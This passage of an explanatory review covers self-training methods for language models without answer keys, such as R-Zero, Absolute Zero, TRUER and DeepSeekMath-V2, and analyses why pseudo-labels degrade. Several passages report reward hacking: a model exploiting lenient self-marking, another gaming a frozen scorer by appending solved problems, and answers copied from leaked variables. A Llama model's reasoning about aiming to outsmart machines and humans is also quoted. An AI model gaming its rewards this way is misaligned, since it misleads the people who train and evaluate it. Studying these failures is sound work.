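|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
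| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | – |

The 4-billion-parameter model made more than four fifths of its gain in the first round. Training the challenger mattered, since a solver that practised on an untrained challenger's problems reached only 45.0%.

Huang and colleagues describe the later decline as a collapse, but after four rounds the three smaller models still retained 92% to 98% of their best accuracy. Longer runs by other researchers showed larger declines. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds. Accuracy peaked at 49.1% in round three and ended at 34.6%, below the 46.2% they measured for the untrained model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran 15 rounds with the same model and saw accuracy fall from 43.0% in round four to 28.9%.

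The labels became less accurate with each round. With GPT-4o's answers as the reference, 79% of R-Zero's pseudo-labels were correct in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three. With Gemini as the reference, on another sample, the figures were 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in round four. One cause is that the challenger's problems got harder, as intended. The solver from round one got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third's.

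However, wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. In round three, label accuracy was 51% for the smallest model and 49% for the 4-billion-parameter model, yet the smallest model lost two points on the benchmarks while the larger one gained slightly. The version that used one network for both roles did worse, peaking after one round, and only 33% of its labels were correct by round three.

The shared shift in Ding's theory may be another cause. The shift grows only while the solver is undecided, and R-Zero keeps problems with agreement between 0.3 and 0.7, which is within Ding's undecided range. R-Zero also replaces these problems every round, so the solver never trains on settled ones. Storing the labels for a round should slow the shift, but the next round's votes would still reflect it. Nobody has tested this explanation on R-Zero.

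### Problems that only look different

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of problems within one batch, so the challenger can avoid it by reusing problems from earlier rounds or by rewording the same exercise. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the challenger did both. The penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. As judged by GPT-4o, the share of new problems that duplicated an earlier one grew from 71% to 84%.

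Li, Huang and colleagues found the same narrowing within a single round. They had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's training problems by kind of exercise. The five most common kinds made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero's word comparison split the most common kind into 22 groups, which weakens the penalty for repetition. If one kind of exercise fills 30% of a batch, each of its problems should receive a penalty of 0.30, but an even split into 22 groups reduces that to about 0.014.

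R-Diverse compares how problems are solved. A 7-billion-parameter coding model writes a short program that solves each problem, with generic names in place of chickens or cars, and a second model turns the program into a vector. A new problem then loses reward for resembling earlier ones:

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25),

where either bracket counts as zero if it is negative. A problem with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and 0.35 on average loses 0.25, half the largest reward available in this version. Problems from earlier rounds, with their stored labels, also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

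Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 42.6% to 52.6% and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 49.2% to 56.5%, with gains in every round. In the same tests, R-Zero's scores fell back to 42.9% and 53.1%. Removing R-Diverse's memory of earlier problems lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing problems by their wording lowered it by 2.1. However, GPT-4o classified 53% of R-Diverse's problems in the last round as duplicates.

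R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero was much smaller when another group measured it. Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description, and its best score in five rounds was 49.8%, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder method that needs no second model to judge similarity. It blocks a random part of the challenger's vocabulary and changes the selection with every batch. If the challenger keeps reusing a template that depends on the word "integers", it will sometimes have to write problems without that word. Formatting tokens are never blocked. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 instead did not work, because the challenger could no longer fill a batch with usable problems.

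Qwen3-8B averaged 38.9% before training. After five rounds, it averaged 39.4% without blocking and 43.8% with a quarter of the vocabulary blocked. These are final scores averaged over three runs, so they don't depend on choosing the best checkpoint. But more than four fifths of the 4.4-point gain from blocking comes from AMC and the two AIME tests, which are small and noisy. The unblocked AMC score has a standard error of 7.7 points. KL-Cov, applied to the challenger, reached 41.6%. On Qwen3-4B, blocking 15% of the vocabulary raised the score by one point, while blocking 25% lowered it by almost two.

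Dineen and colleagues also changed the labels. They reward the solver for matching the answer that the challenger wrote along with the problem, so the result is only indirect evidence about majority votes.

### Problems with no right answer

Variety does not help if the problems make no sense. Li, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to check 200 of R-Zero's problems from each round. The share that were valid, meaning that they had a definite answer, fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Most of the invalid problems contradicted themselves, had no solution or were ambiguous.

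R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the problems it kept in round five were valid, which implies that an invalid problem was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. A solver tends to give scattered answers to a contradictory problem, and both the challenger's reward and the filter favor problems that produce scattered answers.

To measure the damage, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. In one version, 507 were invalid. In the other, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired only those 507. Final accuracy was 46.5% with the invalid problems, almost the same as before training, and 49.9% with the repaired ones. This is good evidence that invalid problems do harm, although repairs by a much stronger model may have improved the problems in other ways.

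The proposed remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver for 15 steps to answer valid problems and reply INVALID to the rest. This training uses 1,943 problems labeled by GPT-5.6-Sol. In later rounds, the solver judges each new problem nine times. If most replies are INVALID, the challenger gets a negative reward and the problem is left out of training.

A frozen copy of the base model also compares each problem with eight others from its batch and rejects the problem if any of them is the same exercise. If a share p of the batch is the same kind of exercise, a problem of that kind passes with probability about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% at p = 0.1 and 6% at p = 0.3. Doubling the number of comparisons made the problems more varied but lowered accuracy, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

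R-Quest raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 46.2% to 51.9% over ten rounds, with the highest score in the last round. At that point, 54.7% of its majority answers to valid problems were correct, compared with 2.1% for R-Zero, with missing answers counted as incorrect.

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a different check on the labels. Its method, DiagEvo, keeps a problem only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With 12 answers, a 6 to 3 split between the top two passes, but a 6 to 5 split does not. This removes problems with close votes, where another sample could easily change the label, but keeps those where a wrong answer leads by the required margin.

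DiagEvo also records why the solver fails. An outside model compares a solution that matches the pseudo-label with one that doesn't, and describes where their reasoning first differs. In one case, two solutions to log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 both found x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x must be greater than 5. The challenger then wrote new problems that required such a check, and DiagEvo marked the weakness as mastered once average agreement on those problems passed 70%. Neither the diagnosis nor the mastery test verifies an answer, so if the pseudo-label is wrong, the diagnosis may attribute the error to the better solution.

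With Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 72.3% in round five, then slipped to 72.0% and 71.4% in the next two rounds. Without the record of weaknesses, accuracy peaked at 69.5% in round three and ended at 68.0%. Many labels were still wrong. On a shared set of round-five problems, label accuracy was 65% without either addition, 72% with the record, and 75% with both the record and the vote rule.

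### When a new round adds nothing

Wang, Li and colleagues try to detect the end of useful training. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's problems and solutions. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

gain = average of −log(probability) per token in the new text − the same average in the old text.

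If the small model has learned the old text perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence of the new text from the old plus the change in entropy. A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the text is becoming narrower, and both are reasons for concern. For example, if two kinds of problem were equally common in the old round and the split is now 90 to 10, the KL divergence is 0.37 and entropy falls by 0.37, so the gain is zero despite a large change. A high gain is less informative, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

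In the 15-round R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. Policy entropy, reward variance and two measures of word variety gave no clear warning. After the peak, the model also found fewer ways to solve problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

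All six methods that Wang, Li and colleagues ran for 15 rounds showed the same rise and fall. R-Diverse was one of them, so its steady improvement over five rounds seems to have been the early part of that pattern.

They propose to stop training once the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Across the six methods, this raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the best checkpoint. Their full method, ATRI, also gives more weight to unfamiliar problems and solutions, which added 1.1 points over the stopping rule alone on Qwen3-4B-Base. Unlike Shafayat and colleagues' early stopping, the rule does not require an answer key. It preserves the gains from a short run but does not make a longer run possible.

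### How long ten rounds are, and who helped

Converting rounds to steps makes them easier to compare with other training. R-Zero, R-Diverse and R-Quest all train the solver for 15 steps per round.

| Method | Longest run in its own paper | Solver steps | Accuracy at the end | Outside help during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 4 rounds | 60 | below its peak | none |
| Vocabulary dropout | 5 rounds | – | above unmodified training on average at the best setting | none |
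| R-Diverse | 5 rounds | 75 | at its peak | a coding model and an encoder measure repetition |
| DiagEvo | 7 rounds | – | just below its peak | an instruction-tuned model diagnoses errors; 600 labeled problems select the checkpoint |
| R-Quest | 10 rounds | 150 | at its peak | GPT-5.6-Sol labels 1,943 problems |

Li, Huang and colleagues used 512 problems per step, so their ten rounds, or 150 steps, covered 76,800 problems, counting repeats. He and colleagues' most stable run covered 64,000 in roughly 1,000 smaller steps. By the same conversion, Li, Huang and colleagues' R-Zero run peaked after about 23,000 problems. In two of the earlier studies, plain majority voting on fixed problem sets had failed after 15,000 to 18,000. Writing new problems therefore seems to have delayed R-Zero's decline only slightly.

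R-Quest is the most stable of these methods over a long run, but it depends on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. That model's labels prepared the solver and then supplied a tenth of its training data in every later round, including verified answers to valid problems. R-Quest also relies on the labels for its validity feedback, the part that mattered most. Accuracy collapsed without that feedback, while removing the novelty check caused only a slight decline late in the run and left accuracy above the untrained model's.

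*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead uses human-written material, showing examples to the challenger and mixing problems into the solver's training. DiagEvo is a less clear case of outside help, because its outside model never supplies answers and can be as small as 4 billion parameters. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter model with a 235-billion-parameter one raised the mathematics score by only a point. But even the smaller model had instruction training that the solver lacked.

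## Rewards checked by computation: Absolute Zero and self-verification

R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its problems got harder, because the solver's own votes determined which answers counted as correct. Other methods also train without a human answer key, but they rely partly or wholly on something other than the model's own judgment to determine which answers are correct. An independent check would break the feedback loop behind the collapses described so far, but these methods vary widely in how independent their checks are.

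### What decides that an answer is right

The table lists rewards roughly in order of their independence from the model in training.

| Reward | What decides | Changes as the model trains? | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the model's probabilities | yes | none |
| Majority vote | the model's most common answer | yes | none |
| Self-verification | the model's verdict on its own answer | yes | none |
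| Tool-checked vote | the vote, with extra weight for answers that a short program reproduces | partly | none |
| Trained verifier | another model that learned from human labels | only if researchers retrain it | yes, for other problems or solutions |
| Program execution or proof checker | fixed rules | no | none |

The first three are internal rewards, the next two combine a language model's judgment with something from outside, and the last is an external check.

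### Python supplies the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write programming puzzles and solve them, as R-Zero's challenger and solver do for mathematics, but with Python deciding what was correct. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so that 103 gives 4. The model can face three kinds of task:

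- **Deduction:** It gets the program and the input 103, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** It gets the program and the output 4, and looks for an input. Any input that works counts, so 40 is as good as 103.
- **Induction:** It gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests that program on pairs the model has not seen.

Python also runs every new program to find the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different results on two runs. The only puzzle people supplied was a starting program that returns its input unchanged.

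The model earns a second reward for writing useful puzzles. It attempts each puzzle several times, and the reward is 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 minus the share of successes. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved four times earns 0.5 and one solved only once earns 0.875. The formula therefore favors puzzles that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. Favoring such puzzles would be a serious mistake under majority voting, because the most common answer to them is usually wrong, but here the stored answer is right however rarely the model finds it.

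### 500 steps with a fixed checker

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. None of them appeared in training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
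| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

Mathematics scores improved more than programming scores, even though the reinforcement learning used only code tasks. Some of the mathematics gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. The 14-billion-parameter model started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter one, which is unlikely to reflect its actual ability, and then made the largest gain.

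Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their 7-billion-parameter coding model reached a combined average of 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size. That earlier model had trained on 57,000 human problems with answers, but it had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same model and trained on self-written puzzles, it averaged 46.8%, slightly below the earlier model's 48.6%.

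Absolute Zero trained for 500 steps with 192 puzzles to solve in each, a total of 96,000 puzzles, counting repeats, compared with about 64,000 problems in He and colleagues' most stable run. It learned from far fewer solutions, however, because it trained on one per puzzle where He and colleagues used eight. It remained stable without a KL penalty, and its learning rate stayed constant, so shrinking updates cannot explain the stability. On benchmarks that resemble the training tasks, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after step 200, while the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off.

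Solutions also grew longer during training, most of all in abduction, where the model tried one input after another until the output matched. Confidence rewards tend to discourage such trial and error, but a reward for the right answer does not.

Absolute Zero does train on correct answers, but it gets them by running programs instead of having people write them. Most questions in mathematics and science do not come with a program that can be run to find the answer.

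### A model that marks its own arithmetic

He et al. tested a weaker kind of check on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as (3 × 7) + 5. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such puzzles. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression was valid and hit the target. That judgment became the reward.

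Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with average log-probability, one of the confidence rewards that had led to repetitive output in the earlier experiments. He et al. also ran ground-truth training for comparison, but they do not quantify the remaining gap.

Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. At the default batch size of 64 puzzles, step 200 comes after about 12,800 puzzles, or three passes through the set. He et al. interpret the dip as the model exploiting its own lenient marking, and the recovery as evidence that it stopped doing so and learned to solve the puzzles.

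The recovery in reward accuracy is weak evidence for that. If a model solves 60% of the puzzles and approves every answer, 60% of its rewards are correct, yet GRPO learns nothing because all the rewards are equal. As the model solves more puzzles, even this useless marker becomes more accurate. True accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising throughout, which is stronger evidence because a useless marker could not explain it.

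The marking also depended on the verification prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts tested, which included an instruction not to look for a new expression and explicit criteria for rejecting an expression. The instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts, rising from just above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. They argue that external checks stay equally reliable as a model improves. That is true of the small program they used to measure reward accuracy, which could have supplied the reward. But the model's verdict changes with its weights and the wording of the prompt, so self-verification is an internal reward, although probably a better one than confidence.

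Self-verification works on Countdown because the expression contains everything needed to check it. But in the digit problem from the beginning, a model has to count again to check whether there are 10 or 15 three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 4. If it forgets about leading zeros when solving the problem, it may well forget about them when marking the answer.

### Votes that count five times

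Code can help with such problems. In Liao and colleagues' tool-checked voting, a small coding model turns each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. Training then rewards solutions that agree with the winning answer, as in TTRL.

In the digit problem, four solutions end in 15, three in 10 and one in 9. If one solution ending in 10 passes the check, 10 wins by seven votes to four. But suppose the coding model also turns one of the solutions ending in 15 into a program that counts from 000 to 999. Python runs the program correctly and returns 15, so 15 now has eight votes and wins again. Running the code doesn't catch mistakes made in translating a solution into code.

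Translation errors were common. The coding model's pass-or-fail verdicts were right 73% to 75% of the time, and at most 39% of the solutions it passed were correct. Rejecting every solution would have been right more often. The check was still informative, because its error rates imply that correct solutions passed at least twice as often as wrong ones. This explains why extra votes worked better than discarding every solution that failed.

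Tool-checked voting beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons across models and benchmarks, usually by a few points. The next table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024, including for a version in which the model being trained writes the checking programs itself.

| Model | TTRL | Model writes its own checks | Coding model writes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
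| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from verification, not from the second model's knowledge. The lower two rows support this, but on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the second model accounts for most of the gain. Running the code also helped on that model, adding 2.5 points to the 18.3% reached with the coding model's judgment alone, a difference of less than one AIME problem.

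The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A language model translated each solution into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver checked whether they were consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

This method uses no correct answers, so it counts as training without ground truth. The check improved the labels in the mathematics runs, but those runs were as short as TTRL's, at 2,400 to 5,000 problems. They ended long before most of the collapses seen with larger training sets.

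### A corrector trained on other problems

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, replaced the tool with a second language model that runs no code and rates each solution from 0 to 9. They first trained this corrector on problems with known answers, giving extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. They then froze it and used it to check majority votes on different problems.

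The corrector examines a solution with the most common answer and accepts that answer if the rating is at least 5. If it rejects the answer, it examines the second most common one. If it rejects both, every rollout earns 0 and the problem gives the model no reward to learn from.

The table shows the final accuracy in percent with a 4-billion-parameter corrector. The AMC row averages three seeds, and the others are single runs.

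| Model and problems | Updates | Majority vote | TRUER | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 90 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 120 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 120 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

Training on the labels raised the accuracy of the corrector's judgments on a fixed set of solutions from 71.9% to 86.5% and cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52.1% to 18.4%. In an AIME run with a 1.7-billion-parameter corrector, accuracy was 19.0% with the untrained version, worse than plain voting, and 21.5% with the trained one.

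TRUER therefore needs no answers to the problems it trains the main model on, but its corrector does need to learn from problems with known answers. This labeled set can be small. The corrector for AIME 2024 learned from the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The method could be useful where old exams have answer keys and new questions do not. It helps less with problems beyond anything people have solved, because there may be no similar labeled problems to learn from.

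A model can also learn less from highly accurate rewards than from ground-truth rewards. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 problems, TRUER raised reward accuracy over the whole run from 75.7% to 96.1%, but the model still finished at 73.6%, ten points below ground-truth training. Part of that gap may come from problems on which the corrector rejects both leading answers, since the model can stay wrong on them indefinitely.

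Freezing the corrector keeps it from drifting with the model, but also gives the model a fixed set of mistakes to exploit. A model trained with Intuitor's frozen scorer exploited it by appending solved problems to its answers. TRUER's runs lasted 90 to 240 updates and covered at most 3,700 problems, so they are a limited test of whether a model would eventually learn similar tricks.

### Grading whole proofs

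The Chinese company DeepSeek used a trained verifier on a much larger scale. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, where there is often no final answer to compare with a key. They began with 17,503 competition problems and had experts grade a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to predict those grades and list each proof's flaws.

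The verifier could still give a bad proof the right grade while listing flaws that didn't exist. The experts therefore graded the verifier's analyses too, and a second verifier learned from those grades to check whether the listed flaws were real. With the second verifier's feedback, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by that same verifier.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's quality and 0.24 to the accuracy of its self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model rates it as perfect and 0.24 if the model rates it accurately, while a perfect proof rated accurately earns 1. The model therefore gets more reward for assessing a failed proof accurately, and the most for finding and fixing its mistakes first.

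As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof and having further runs check any flaw it reported. If these runs confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If they confirmed no flaw, it received 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or removed from the training set. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading completely.

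Repeated checking catches flaws that the verifier sometimes overlooks. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognize a certain kind of flaw at all, more analyses do not help, and the procedure labels the proof as perfect. A large majority vote has the same weakness. In this procedure, the label is also used in the verifier's next round of training, so the verifier could keep missing that kind of flaw. In quality checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgment, which is reassuring for flaws that experts can still find.

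Human experts also graded the finished system's proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score that year was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with a pool of 64 candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds.

These results are strong evidence that a learned verifier can guide a capable model well beyond problems with short answers. They are weaker evidence about training without ground truth, because both verifiers were built using human grades. They also describe the finished system, while testing stability would require tracking accuracy throughout training.

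### What an exact check still misses

Python and proof checkers avoid the blind spots of a learned verifier, but they check only what they are programmed to check. Some of Absolute Zero's programs contained variables that revealed the answer, and a model that copies such an answer earns the full reward. Zhao and colleagues tried removing these variables but kept them because performance fell. They suspect that the model still reasons usefully when the answer is visible.

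Absolute Zero also tested asking the model to build new programs from earlier ones, to make the puzzles harder over time. The model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result. These puzzles were valid and had correct answers, but they were no harder. The paper also reports signs of collapse when mainly recent programs were used as examples for new puzzles, so correct answers alone do not keep a curriculum the model writes for itself from degenerating.

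A finite set of tests can also pass a wrong program. In the digit-sum example, a program that returns the remainder after division by 9 is correct whenever the digits add up to 8 or less. If all the hidden inputs are like 12, 40 and 103, the program passes, even though it would return 0 for 999 instead of 27. The description that accompanies an induction task is another weak point, because Absolute Zero does not constrain it. If the description is misleading, Python still checks the solver's answer against the original program.

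Checking only the result also leaves the reasoning unsupervised. While devising a puzzle, the Llama model in *Absolute Zero* wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues flagged this as a safety concern, but the reward did not discourage it.

In formal proof languages such as Lean, a computer verifies every step of the reasoning, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. This matters for training at scale because people cannot translate every problem by hand. He and colleagues point to AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. If such a translation of the digit problem allowed numbers to begin with zero, a proof checker would certify 15 as the correct answer to the translated problem, and training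 would reward the same mistake that the original majority vote did.
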